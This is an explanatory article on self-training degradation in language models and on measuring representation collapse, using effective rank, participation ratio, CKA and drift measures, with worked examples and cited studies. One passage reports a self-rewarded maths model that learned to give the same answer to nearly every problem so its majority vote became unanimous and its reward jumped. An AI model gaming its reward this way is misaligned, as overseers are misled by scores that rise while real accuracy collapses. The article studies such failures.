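# Representation collapse inside neural networks as an early warning of self-training degradation

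## What is self-training degradation, and why look for it inside the network?

Self-training degradation is a decline in a machine-learning model whose training data, labels or rewards come from the model itself. It is mainly a concern for generative models, especially language models, which learn from large bodies of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of one) and can then produce text. Developers train on this text because good human writing is in limited supply and model output is cheap to produce. The decline can continue for several rounds of training while the metrics developers monitor hold steady or even improve. Some researchers therefore look inside the network to see whether the damage appears there before it appears in the outputs.

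In a self-training loop, a model trains on its own outputs. An operator gives a set of prompts to the current checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts) and collects the outputs. A filter, vote or scoring rule may then discard some of them, or attach a label or reward. The operator trains the model on what remains, saves the new checkpoint and repeats the process from there. Each full pass is called a generation. None of these steps requires information from outside the loop, so an error that survives one generation becomes training data for the next.

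The simplest form of the loop is fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on text the model generated. Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, had the model write 3,000 passages of 256 tokens at each generation, then trained it on them for one pass with no human text mixed in. Another form uses real questions but trains the model on its own answers, known as pseudo-labels. A common method is to sample several answers to each question and treat the most frequent one as correct. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, can use the same vote to set rewards. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, did this with a mathematics model of seven billion parameters. At each step, they drew 16 problems and sampled 32 solutions to each. They gave a solution a reward of 1 if its final answer agreed with the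 majority and 0 otherwise, without using the true answers, and then updated the model once.

### Model collapse and what real data does about it

The best-known outcome of such loops is model collapse, in which the model's output loses rare content and, later, quality. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described two stages in 2023. In early collapse, the model loses information about the tails of the original distribution, which contain its rare content. In late collapse, it blends different kinds of content and settles on a distribution that barely resembles the original. Early collapse is hard to see because most test scores are averages. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the expected loss over all real data can stay flat while the loss on rare data rises.

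They also found that the term has no settled meaning. In 28 papers they counted eight definitions, some of which conflict, so one team can count a curve as collapse while another does not. Their clearest example is a textbook loop that repeatedly fits a bell curve to data, samples from the fit, and refits to the samples. The variance shrinks to zero and the tails vanish, but the distance from the original distribution grows without limit because the mean drifts, so a reader who saw only the total distance would misidentify the cause.

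The alarming results of 2023 and 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. Herel found in *Collapse of Self-trained Language Models* that extended self-training of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, led to repetitive output, and other groups reported similar declines in image models. Many of these experiments discarded all earlier data at every generation, which Schaeffer and colleagues argue no serious developer does. When the data accumulate instead, the damage tends to stay bounded.

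Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, give the exact condition for the bell-curve case. Each round adds a batch of real and generated samples to a growing pool, and the fit treats all samples alike. Let α be the generated share of the batch and w the batch's weight in the pool. The fit converges to the truth if and only if the sum of (1 − α)w over all rounds is infinite, which means real data must keep adding information. Any fixed real share above zero satisfies this. However, the mean converges more slowly once more than half of each batch is generated, and arbitrarily slowly as that share approaches one. The result also depends on the setting being well behaved. *When Models Don't Collapse*, a 2025 theoretical paper, proves a similar guarantee for a wider family of models, but also constructs cases outside its assumptions in which collapse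 happens arbitrarily fast.

In most experiments with language models, mixing synthetic and natural text is safe and often works better than using web text alone. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than a thousand models of up to three billion parameters. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one third machine-rephrased text and two thirds natural web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. However, mixtures containing machine-written textbooks showed patterns that collapse theory predicts. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) puts the best synthetic share at about 12.5% for a three-billion-parameter model and 25% for a six-billion-parameter model. These findings cover one round of training, while a self-training loop has many rounds.

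Adding a little real data to a self-training loop does not reliably prevent degradation. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) added 5% of fresh verified code to a loop that already filtered its programs by running them. After five rounds, the score was 18% of its starting value, against 25% without the addition. This does not contradict the theorem, because the loop replaced its training set every round and ran for only five rounds. But an operator who mixes in some real data still has to measure whether the loop is degrading.

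### Scores that improve while the model gets worse

Training loss, the share of outputs that pass the filter, and the reward are the natural things to measure because the loop already produces them. The code experiment by Song and colleagues shows how these measures fail. They trained four code-writing models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters for five rounds. In each round, the model wrote programs for a fixed pool of prompts, a gate selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on the selection for 3,000 steps. Some gates were external, such as a check that the program compiles. Others relied on the model's own judgement. One ranked programs by perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text (the exponential of its average loss per token), and kept those with the lowest. Another compared the probabilities the model gave to the labels "good" and "bad".

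With the perplexity gate, SantaCoder, the smallest model, accepted more of its own code as the code got worse. The share of programs accepted rose from 16.7% in round one to 23.5% in round five. The share of problems it solved on MBPP+, a set of introductory Python tasks with strict tests, fell from 29.4% before the loop began to 14.3% in round one and 3.2% in round five.

The rise in acceptance is hard to interpret, because the stated rule was to keep the best quarter, which should hold the acceptance rate constant, and the tables do not show why it moved. For the good-or-bad gate, which Song and colleagues call the clearest case of rubber-stamping, the rate is 25% in every round by construction. In StarCoder2, a three-billion-parameter model, acceptance under the perplexity gate hardly moved (24.4% to 24.2%) while the MBPP+ score halved. Acceptance therefore rose in some models and stayed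 flat in others, and it gave no warning of the decline in either case. Training loss gave no warning either. In StarCoder2 with no gate, it fell from 0.20 to 0.10 between rounds one and five, while the MBPP+ score dropped from 29.6% to 17.2%.

The mechanism is easy to write down. Let p(c) be the probability that the model writes program c for a given task, and r(c) the probability that the gate accepts it. The next model trains on the distribution

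q(c) = p(c) r(c) / Z,

where Z is the average acceptance over everything the model writes. Suppose the gate gives every program that the model is likely to write the same score κ. Then Z is also κ, the two cancel, and q equals p: training with the filter is identical to training without it. A gate that always keeps the top quarter never reaches this limit exactly, but its scores can stop tracking correctness, which is nearly as bad.

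Liu's experiment shows the same problem in ordinary prose. It followed GPT-2 through eleven generations, counting the released model as generation 0, and measured the model's perplexity on its own text. Perplexity first rose from 41.2 to 44.5, then fell at every generation, ending at 13.1. By then question marks had fallen by 92%, passive constructions by 56% and subjunctives by 53%. An operator looking at perplexity would have missed these losses and seen a model growing steadily more sure of its language. The usual statistics of complexity would not have revealed them either, because they went up. Words grew longer, vocabulary within a passage grew more varied, and parse trees (diagrams of which word depends on which) grew deeper. The sentences had become long chains joined by words like "however" and "moreover", whose frequency more than doubled.

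Liu includes a matched control, which many studies of such loops lack, by training the same kind of model on human text instead. In the control, deeper grammatical structures did not tend to decay faster, so ordinary fine-tuning does not explain this pattern. The details vary with the model. In Pythia-1.4B, which is about eleven times the size of GPT-2, passives fell by half but question marks became 44% more common.

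A model's votes on its own answers are no safer a signal than perplexity. Shafayat and colleagues' mathematics model, trained on a large set of competition problems, at first improved about as fast as one trained on true answers. Its accuracy on unseen problems peaked at around 400 to 600 steps and later collapsed, just as its self-assigned reward jumped. The model had begun giving the same final answer to nearly every problem, which guarantees a unanimous vote.

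In all of these cases, the loop produces the measure, so the measure changes along with what it measures. Tests written by people avoid this problem, but they cover only what someone thought to include. Without a gate, SantaCoder fell from 17.2% to 1.9% on MBPP+ between rounds one and five. On HumanEval+, another set of Python problems, it fell less, from 9.2% to 7.3%, and a team that tracked only that benchmark might well have let the loop continue.

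### Inside the network

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called a hidden state, or representation. The next layer computes a new hidden state for the token from its current one and those of the other tokens it can attend to. The smallest GPT-2 model has twelve layers, and each hidden state contains 768 numbers. Each hidden state is therefore a point in a 768-dimensional space, where inputs that the network treats similarly tend to lie close together.

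A two-dimensional example shows what might go wrong. A layer that computes only two numbers per sentence might map a statement, a question, a command and a wish to (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2), the corners of a diamond. After some generations of self-training, it might map the same sentences to (2, 2), (−2, −2), (0, 0) and (0, 0). These points all lie on one line, and the layer's output is now the same for the command and the wish.

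Each number has a variance of 2 before and after, so looking at them separately would miss the change, which is in how they vary together. The covariance matrix records this in a square table, with the variance of each number on the diagonal and the degree to which each pair rises and falls together off the diagonal. Its eigenvalues give the amount of spread along the cloud's main axes, whatever their direction. They are 2 and 2 for the diamond, and 4 and 0 for the line. The total spread is unchanged, but all of it is now in one direction. Much of the later evidence relies on measures of effective rank, which summarise how evenly the total is spread across a few hundred such eigenvalues.

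The four sentences stayed the same so that any change in the cloud would come from the model. If the inputs were the model's latest outputs, the cloud could shrink merely because the text had become monotonous, and the measurement would be a roundabout way of reading the outputs. Song and colleagues define their covariance over each round's training data and keep the map from text to points fixed, so a change in the covariance reflects the data. Isolating the model requires the reverse, which is to run a fixed collection of inputs, called an anchor set, through every checkpoint. Anchor sets are also the best reason to expect internal measurements to be useful, because they can test how a model handles material that its own outputs no longer contain. For example, a model that has stopped writing questions can still receive them as input. Experiments are needed to find out whether its handling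 of them deteriorates early, late or not at all.

The word "collapse" has three uses here. Model collapse is a change in the distribution of outputs. Representation collapse is the concentration of hidden states into few directions or a small region. It may accompany or precede model collapse, but neither is part of the other's definition. Neural collapse occurs in classifiers, networks that sort inputs into categories. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe it as a structure that emerges late in training, when the last-layer points of each category converge on a single point and the points for different categories move as far apart as they can. A ten-category classifier in this state uses only nine directions, however many numbers its last layer has, and may still sort its inputs very well, so using few directions (low rank) is not in itself a symptom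 of degradation.

### What an early warning has to do

An internal measurement counts as an early warning only if it changes before the visible failure, meaning the fall in quality that ordinary output checks detect. A study that measures both once per generation cannot detect a lead shorter than one generation, and a study that compares only the first and last checkpoints cannot show which changed first.

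The warning sign also must not appear in healthy runs. All training changes hidden states, including training on excellent human text, so a drop in rank during a self-training loop means little without a matched control. That control would use the same starting model, budget and settings, but train on fresh real data. Song and colleagues compare gates with one another and with no gate, but none of their five main regimes is such a control.

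Finally, an internal signal has to add something to simpler checks on the outputs, which may be the hardest condition to meet. Xie and Hu list two signs that are easy to monitor: falling entropy (the model's average uncertainty about the next token) and a shrinking number of distinct word sequences. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025), which covers models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, found that calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, worsened one or two iterations before accuracy did. Shafayat and colleagues could pick the right moment to stop training by using a small set of problems with known answers. For GPT-2, counting question marks would have given much of the same warning as an internal signal, but the same count would have been misleading for Pythia-1.4B. An internal signal would be worth measuring if it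 worked across models where such a count does not, or if it changed before calibration and entropy did.

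## How are the spread and drift of a network's representations measured?

The spread of a network's representations is the scatter of its hidden states around their average at one checkpoint. Drift is the distance between the representations at two checkpoints, one of which is usually the reference model, the copy saved before self-training began. Most measures of spread or drift start from a table of hidden states, with one row per token or text and one column per coordinate. How researchers fill this table can change the result as much as which formula they use.

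### From an anchor set to a spectrum

The operator first chooses an anchor set of texts and keeps it unchanged for the life of the loop. In *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 12,000 prompts with reference responses, balanced across general instructions, mathematics, code, safety refusals, long reasoning and factual text. (This is a different group from the Liu who tracked GPT-2's grammar.) At every checkpoint the model reads the reference response instead of writing its own, a practice called teacher forcing, so every checkpoint processes the same tokens. In a self-training loop, the anchor set should also include material that the loop may lose. For instance, subjunctives are rare in ordinary web text, so a model could get much worse at handling them while an average over such text hardly changed.

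The next choice is which layers and token positions to measure. In a model that reads from left to right, only the last token's hidden state can draw on the whole text, so some studies keep only that one. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) does this with single sentences. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues) does it with 15,000 web passages, mainly at the last layer. Liu and colleagues sample tokens from the whole text, and also analyse the prompt, the early response, the late response and the reasoning separately. They are concerned that training on long reasoning may leave the prompt's hidden states intact while those late in the response become more similar to each other.

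Let H be the resulting table, with n rows and d columns. Subtracting each column's mean centres the cloud of points on zero and gives a new table, X. The covariance matrix is then

C = XᵀX / (n − 1),

and its eigenvalues, from largest to smallest, are λ₁, λ₂, …, λ_d. This list is the spectrum. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives the variance shares p₁, p₂, …, p_d, which add up to one. Software often gets them from the singular values of X, written σᵢ, which measure the cloud's extent along the same axes in units of length instead of length squared: λᵢ = σᵢ² / (n − 1).

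### Measures of spread

Effective rank condenses the spectrum into one number. In 2007 Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed treating a matrix's normalised singular values as probabilities and taking the exponential of their entropy. The singular values of a covariance matrix are its eigenvalues, so for C the formula is

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

This measure equals 1 when all the variance lies along one direction, and k when the variance is split equally among k directions. When the variance is split unevenly, it gives the number of equally strong directions that would have the same entropy.

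The participation ratio is another count of directions:

participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ² = 1 / Σ pᵢ².

Del Giudice (2020) explains in *Effective Dimensionality* that the participation ratio and the effective rank come from one family of entropies, and that the participation ratio gives more weight to the largest eigenvalues. It therefore never exceeds the effective rank. The effective rank responds more to the many small eigenvalues, so it is the better candidate for detecting a loss of rare content, provided that rare content occupies low-variance directions.

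Top-k variance is the share of the total variance held by the k largest eigenvalues. Liu and colleagues report it for k = 1, 8 and 32. The spectral decay exponent, α, describes how fast the eigenvalues fall off, assuming that λᵢ is proportional to i^(−α). The tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the first if α is 1 and a hundredth if α is 2. An analyst can estimate α from the slope of a line fitted to the eigenvalues on logarithmic axes, so the estimate depends on which eigenvalues the fit includes. The log-determinant, Σ ln λᵢ, tracks the volume of the cloud of representations and falls without limit as the variance in any one direction approaches zero.

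The table below applies these measures to two spectra, each with four directions and a total variance of 1. The leading direction's share of the variance is twice as large in the second spectrum as in the first.

| Measure | Shares 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | Shares 0.8, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, from eigenvalues | 3.60 | 2.03 |
| Effective rank, from singular values of X | 3.88 | 3.29 |
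| Participation ratio | 3.33 | 1.53 |
| Top-1 variance | 40% | 80% |
| Decay exponent (line through all four) | 0.92 | 2.10 |
| Log-determinant | −6.03 | −8.52 |

The first two rows apply the same definition to different matrices, one to C and the other to X. The singular values of X are the square roots of the eigenvalues of C, up to a constant factor. Taking square roots shrinks the ratios between unequal values, so the spectrum looks more even. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022), a method for judging image models without labels, uses the singular values of the table of representations itself, and its formula has no centring step. Li and colleagues also call their measure RankMe but compute it from the eigenvalues of the covariance.

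Between the two spectra in the table, effective rank falls by 44% when computed from eigenvalues but by 15% when computed from singular values, so an alarm set at a 20% fall would sound only if it used eigenvalues. Liu and colleagues use another variant, dividing effective rank by d, which puts it between 0 and 1. Garrido and colleagues recommend their measure only for comparing runs of the same training method, because factors other than rank also affect performance.

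The measures based on shares don't depend on the size of the cloud. If every hidden state shrinks by half, every eigenvalue falls to a quarter and the shares stay the same. Roy and Vetterli prove that multiplying a matrix by any non-zero constant leaves its effective rank unchanged. A model whose hidden states were all shrinking towards one point could therefore keep the same effective rank until they had almost reached it. The total variance, Σ λᵢ, does fall as the states shrink, and reporting it takes no extra computation. The log-determinant falls too, but it also changes with the cloud's shape, so a drop could come from either. Halving every hidden state in the first spectrum lowers the log-determinant by 5.5, more than twice the drop between the two columns of the table. At the last layer such shrinkage may be harmless, because most language models rescale the final hidden state to a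 standard size before turning it into next-token probabilities.

A cloud of vectors can also be tight and still vary in many directions. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind*, asked 15 models for metaphors about twelve topics and turned each answer into a vector with a separate text encoder. Of the 750 metaphors about time, 80.5% compared it to a river. Time was the least diverse topic when measured by the average similarity of answers from the same model. But it was the second most diverse by effective rank and the most diverse by participation ratio, because the little variation in the answers was spread across many directions.

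Cosine similarity is one way to measure how tightly representations cluster. It is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites. Its average over pairs of hidden states is the usual measure of anisotropy. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) describes how language-model representations often lie in a narrow cone, so that even unrelated content has high cosine similarity. It also cites doubts about whether this is a defect, and evidence that some of the metrics are brittle.

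Much of the average cosine can come from an offset that all the hidden states share. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but centring turns them into (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. Liu and colleagues therefore compute the average both before and after centring. The centred average is also flawed, because centred vectors add up to zero and so their positive and negative cosines tend to cancel, however the vectors are distributed. If all n centred vectors have the same length, the average over pairs of different vectors is exactly −1/(n − 1). Squaring each cosine before averaging, as the same group does in a training penalty, prevents the cancellation. But for vectors of equal length, the average squared cosine over all pairs (counting each vector with itself) is exactly one divided by the participation ratio, so it adds little if that ratio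 is already reported.

### Measures of drift

Two checkpoints can have identical spectra and still arrange the anchor texts quite differently. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced as a way to compare networks, tests for this. For each checkpoint, it takes the inner product of every pair of centred hidden states, which gives an n-by-n record of which texts the model treats as similar. It then measures how well the two records agree. For centred tables X and Y, the usual linear version is

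CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 when the two patterns match up to scale and 0 when they have nothing in common. For the move from diamond to line in the earlier four-sentence example, ‖YᵀX‖² is 128, ‖XᵀX‖ is 11.3 and ‖YᵀY‖ is 16, which gives a CKA of 0.71.

Rotating or uniformly rescaling the whole cloud leaves CKA unchanged. Because of the centring, so does shifting all the hidden states by the same amount, a property that *Contravariance Theory* (2026) sets out formally. Leaving out the centring creates a worse problem, because a shared offset can then hide a change in the cloud's shape. If every hidden state in the four-sentence example is offset by (10, 0) at both checkpoints, the uncentred formula gives a CKA above 0.999 for the same move from diamond to line, because the offset dominates every inner product.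 *RL's Razor* (2025) writes out the centring step in full, but the CKA formula that Liu and colleagues print uses the uncentred table, so anyone comparing published values should check whether the code includes the centring.

Even when computed correctly, CKA has a weakness as an early warning. It weights directions by their variance, so it hardly registers changes in low-variance directions, where a loss of rare content might first appear. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, cite earlier work in which deleting low-variance directions made little difference to CKA, even when it significantly lowered the accuracy of simple classifiers trained on the hidden states.

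The other weakness is a sensitivity to outliers. Davari and colleagues prove that if a single hidden state moves very far away while all the others stay put, CKA approaches

(‖x‖² / average ‖x‖²) · √(participation ratio) / (n − 1),

where x is the centred hidden state before it moved. With 10,000 anchor texts, a participation ratio of 100 and an outlier that began at a typical distance from the centre, the limit is 0.001. A value that usually means total dissimilarity would then reflect one text in 10,000. They also show that a later layer can ignore such a shift completely, so the model's behaviour need not change.

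Ding, Denain and Steinhardt report in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that common similarity measures often disagree on basic questions, such as whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations. Canonical correlation analysis, an older alternative, ignores how much variance each direction has. It is unaffected by invertible linear transformations, and Kornblith and colleagues prove that any such measure returns the same value for all full-rank tables with at least as many coordinates as examples. It would therefore be useless with 500 anchor texts and 768 coordinates.

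To find out whether the main directions themselves have turned, an analyst can compare the leading subspaces. Let the columns of Q_s and Q_t be the k leading eigenvectors (the main axes) at checkpoints s and t. Their overlap is

‖Q_sᵀQ_t‖² / k,

which is the average squared cosine of the angles between the two subspaces. It is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Two random subspaces have an average overlap of k/d, or about 0.01 for 8 directions out of 768. Liu and colleagues use this formula for updates to the weights, but it works just as well for hidden states. A rotation of the cloud, which leaves CKA unchanged, usually lowers the overlap. Anything outside the top k directions has no effect on it, nor does the division of variance among them. It also becomes unstable when the eigenvalues on either side of the cut-off are nearly equal. The diamond has two equal eigenvalues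 and so no leading direction at all, and a slight change in the sample could turn the computed one by a right angle.

Since centring discards any shared shift, an analyst has to measure it separately. Let μ_t be the mean hidden state at generation t. A normalised form of its movement is

‖μ_t − μ_(t−1)‖ / √(total variance at t − 1),

which expresses the shift as a fraction of the cloud's typical radius. Some analysts divide by the length of the previous mean instead, so a report should name the denominator. This measure says nothing about shape: in the move from diamond to line, the mean stays at zero. It also matters whether the comparison is with the previous generation or the reference model. Ten steps of 0.1 add up to 1.0 if they all go the same way, but only to about 0.3 if each is at right angles to the others. (Both figures assume that the radius stays constant.) Step drift alone cannot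 distinguish these cases.

Relative weight distance requires no anchor set. It is ‖θ_t − θ₀‖ / ‖θ₀‖, where θ_t is the list of all the model's weights at generation t and θ₀ is the list for the reference model. However, it is only loosely related to the model's behaviour. Kornblith and colleagues note that transforming one layer's activations by an invertible matrix, and the next layer's weights by its inverse, leaves the output unchanged, so weights can change a lot without affecting the output. A small change to a few important weights can also have a large effect.

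Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares output probabilities. At each position in the anchor texts, let p_t(v) be the probability that the current model gives to token v, and p₀(v) the reference model's. The divergence from the reference model is

KL(p_t ‖ p₀) = Σ p_t(v) ln [p_t(v) / p₀(v)],

averaged over positions. Swapping the two models gives a different number, and the difference is largest for rare content. Suppose the reference model gives a rare word a probability of 1% and a common word the other 99%, and self-training reduces the rare word to 0.01%. The formula above gives 0.0095. With the models swapped it gives 0.036, nearly four times as much, because the rare word now counts at its original frequency. The choice of text matters for the same reason. If the average runs over the current model's own samples, contexts that the model no longer produces drop out of the measurement.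 On any text, KL divergence misses changes to hidden states that do not affect the next-token probabilities, so it is better thought of as an output-side check than an internal one.

### What can distort the numbers

A centred table with n rows has at most n − 1 non-zero eigenvalues, because its rows add up to zero, so the last row is determined by the others. An anchor set of 500 sentences therefore cannot give a rank above 499, even in a model with 4,096 coordinates. When n is no larger than d, at least one eigenvalue is zero, so the log-determinant is minus infinity. Adding a small constant δ to every eigenvalue keeps the result finite, but the result then depends partly on δ. If δ is one millionth, each zero eigenvalue contributes −13.8.

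Bias sets in well before that limit. Sample eigenvalues are more spread out than the true ones, as Del Giudice explains, with the large ones too large and the small ones too small, so a small sample makes the cloud look narrower than it is. Chun and colleagues estimate the size of the effect for the participation ratio. When every neuron is available, as in a language model, their result reduces to

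1 / measured value ≈ 1/n + 1 / true value,

provided that the hidden states have similar lengths and both n and the true value are large. (Recordings from a brain capture only some of its neurons, which adds a further term.) If the true value is 100, then 100 texts give a reading of about 50, 1,000 texts give 91 and 10,000 give 99. Keeping the anchor set fixed stops this bias from varying with n, but a small set still mutes real changes. With 100 texts, a fall in the true value from 200 to 100 appears as a fall from 67 to 50. Tokens from the same passage resemble one another, so 10,000 tokens from 100 passages are worth fewer than 10,000 independent rows.

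The bias comes from terms in the formula that multiply a row by itself. Chun and colleagues remove it by averaging only over combinations of different rows. They tested the correction on the language model Llama 3, with 483 sentences in each of nine languages. The corrected estimate held steady as they used fewer sentences, while the standard one fell. With a tenth of the sentences, the standard estimate was far too low at every layer, although its pattern across layers stayed roughly the same. Del Giudice recommends a different correction, which shrinks the largest eigenvalues and raises the smallest.

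Noise can instead raise the count. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) considers tables in which each row is a token's average representation over several contexts. The error in these averages spreads roughly evenly over all d directions, which inflates the participation ratio. The error is larger in better models, whose representations vary more with context, so the bias differs between the models being compared. Computing the covariance between averages from two separate halves of the contexts corrects for this, because the independent errors cancel on average.

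CKA needs a large sample too. For image models, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA was stable across 500 random subsets of 10,000 images each. A version of CKA that emphasises close neighbours varied slightly more, even with 30,000 images.

When one direction dominates the variance, the participation ratio and effective rank barely change as smaller directions vanish, and collecting more data does not help. For example, if one of a layer's 768 directions has 90% of the variance and the other 767 share the rest equally, the participation ratio is 1.23 and the effective rank is 2.69. If 384 of the smaller directions then vanish and the remaining 383 take over their variance, the participation ratio is still 1.23 and the effective rank falls only to 2.51. Without the dominant direction, both measures would have dropped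 from 767 to 383. An analyst can therefore also report the measures with the largest few directions removed. Rescaling every coordinate to the same variance, which amounts to using correlations instead of covariances, helps when a single coordinate has unusually large variance, but not when the dominant direction runs across many coordinates. It also gives nearly constant coordinates as much weight as any other.

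The anchor set can create a dominant direction. Suppose a model represents prose and code as two clouds, each with a variance of 1 in the same 100 directions, and the centres of the clouds lie 20 units apart along another direction. Either kind of text alone has a participation ratio of 100. An even mixture has a ratio of about 4, because the gap between the clouds accounts for half the total variance. With 90% prose and 10% code, the ratio is about 13. The model is the same in every case, so changing the mix of prompts halfway through a loop could produce a false alarm or a false recovery. Computing each measure separately for each kind of text, as well as for the fixed mixture, would help distinguish a change in the mix from a change in the model.

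Values also differ between layers. In Llama 3, Chun and colleagues found that dimensionality rises towards the middle layers and then falls, so a figure from layer 10 of one model is a poor guide to layer 30 of another. Whether the layers change together is less clear. Li and colleagues report that the trends they found during pretraining were stable across layers, sample sizes and passage lengths, and that the last layer was enough to track them. Liu and colleagues, who studied the later stages of training, found that different kinds of data narrowed different bands of layers. Self-training usually starts from a finished model, which is closer to their setting, so measuring only the last layer would be risky. An operator who measures several layers should still decide beforehand which will count, since one of them is likely to change by chance.

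### Hidden states and embeddings of the output text

"Embedding" can mean a row in the table of token vectors at a model's input or, as in RankMe, the output of an extra network attached during training. In studies of model collapse, it often means a vector computed from finished text by a separate encoder that the loop does not train. The same formulas for spread apply to these vectors, so a reported fall in effective rank may not reflect the internal representations of the model in the loop.

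Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, compute the log-determinant of MMᵀ, where the columns of M are embeddings of the model's output texts. Because MMᵀ is a sum over texts rather than an average, its log-determinant grows with the sample even when the model is healthy. If each embedding has m coordinates, doubling the number of texts adds m ln 2, which is 532 for m = 768. They therefore subtract m ln n, where n is the number of texts, and add a small constant to the eigenvalues to avoid infinite values. The estimation error depends mainly on how many embeddings the operator examines, and hardly at all on how many outputs the model has produced. The method needs no access to weights or hidden states, so an outsider can apply it to a deployed system.

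Because the encoder is fixed, a fall in spread here means that the outputs have become more alike. On an anchor set, where the inputs are fixed, a fall means that the network represents the same inputs more similarly. Some studies feed each checkpoint's own outputs back through that checkpoint, so a fall could have either cause.

Embeddings of output text also need their own baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median cosine similarity of about 0.11 between answers to unrelated prompts, and 0.70 to 0.72 between answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. If a self-training loop gradually drew its outputs from fewer prompts, it would therefore appear to be collapsing by this measure, even if the model's answers to each prompt were as varied as before.

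## Why would training on its own outputs narrow a model's representations?

Training a model on its own outputs can narrow its representations only if each new model is an imperfect copy of the last. In the ungated loop that Song and colleagues describe, each new model is the one that best fits the current model's samples. With unlimited samples, the current model is already the best fit, so nothing changes. Theorists have analysed three imperfections that can cause narrowing: a training penalty that favours simple functions, a finite number of samples, and a retraining step that preserves some kinds of variation better than others. Their results are exact only for models much simpler than a language model.

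### Self-distillation and the loss of weak components

In self-distillation, a new copy of a model trains on the old copy's predictions. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) analyses this for curve fitting. Among all functions whose mean squared error on the training points is within a tolerance ε, the method picks the one with the smallest penalty, such as the least curved. It then replaces the labels with that function's predictions and fits again.

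The fitted function is a sum of components, each with a strength d that depends on how similar the training inputs are to one another. Every round multiplies each component by

d / (d + c),

where c is the weight of the penalty. The factor is always below one, and it is smallest for the weakest components. Rare content tends to be weak in this sense. A group of m nearly identical inputs, unlike anything else in the training set, gives a component whose strength is proportional to m.

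If c stays the same in every round, the method is ridge regression, a standard form of penalised fitting. Borup and Andersen (2021) studied this version in *Even Your Teacher Needs Guidance*. The table below compares it with the fixed-error version of Mobahi and colleagues for components with strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1. Every component starts at 1, and c is 0.1 in the first round of both versions.

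| Round | Fixed penalty: d = 10 | d = 1 | d = 0.1 | Fixed error: d = 10 | d = 1 | d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.500 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.250 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.087 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.063 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.000 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.031 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

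With a fixed penalty, the strong component is nearly intact after ten rounds, while the weak one has almost vanished. Both are gone by round five if the error tolerance is fixed instead. The labels shrink each round but the tolerance does not, so the fit can become looser relative to the labels. The penalty weight rises from 0.1 to about 19 by round four, and in round five a function that is zero everywhere is close enough to the labels. The stopping rule therefore matters as much as the number of rounds. If the model fits its labels exactly, nothing shrinks, because each round reproduces the same predictions.

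Keeping some of the true labels prevents the collapse to zero. Borup and Andersen give the true labels a weight α and the previous predictions a weight 1 − α. With a fixed penalty λ, repeated rounds then converge to the result of a single ordinary fit with penalty λ/α. If α is 0.25 in the example above, the three components settle at 0.96, 0.71 and 0.20. The weak one is still less than half its value after round one. This method needs true labels for the training inputs, which don't exist when a model trains on its own free-form text.

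Real networks show a pattern consistent with the theory. Mobahi and colleagues trained image classifiers (ResNet and VGG networks) on their own predictions for more than ten rounds. Accuracy on test images rose and then fell, while accuracy on the original training labels declined. Networks stopped early at the same loss had different test accuracy, so a looser fit alone does not explain the result.

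The link to representations is weaker. The theory also applies to networks so wide that training them is equivalent to curve fitting with a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. In that limit, the internal features barely change, and self-distillation changes only how the network combines them. The function could therefore collapse to zero while the effective rank of the hidden states stayed the same.

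### Finite samples

Sampling loses information even without a penalty, as in the loop that repeatedly refits a Gaussian (a bell curve) to its own samples. A maximum-likelihood fit to n samples measures spread around the samples' own mean, which lies closer to them than the true mean does. The estimated variance is therefore too small, averaging 1 − 1/n times the true variance. With 100 samples per round, the expected variance falls to about 90% of its original value after ten rounds and to half after 69.

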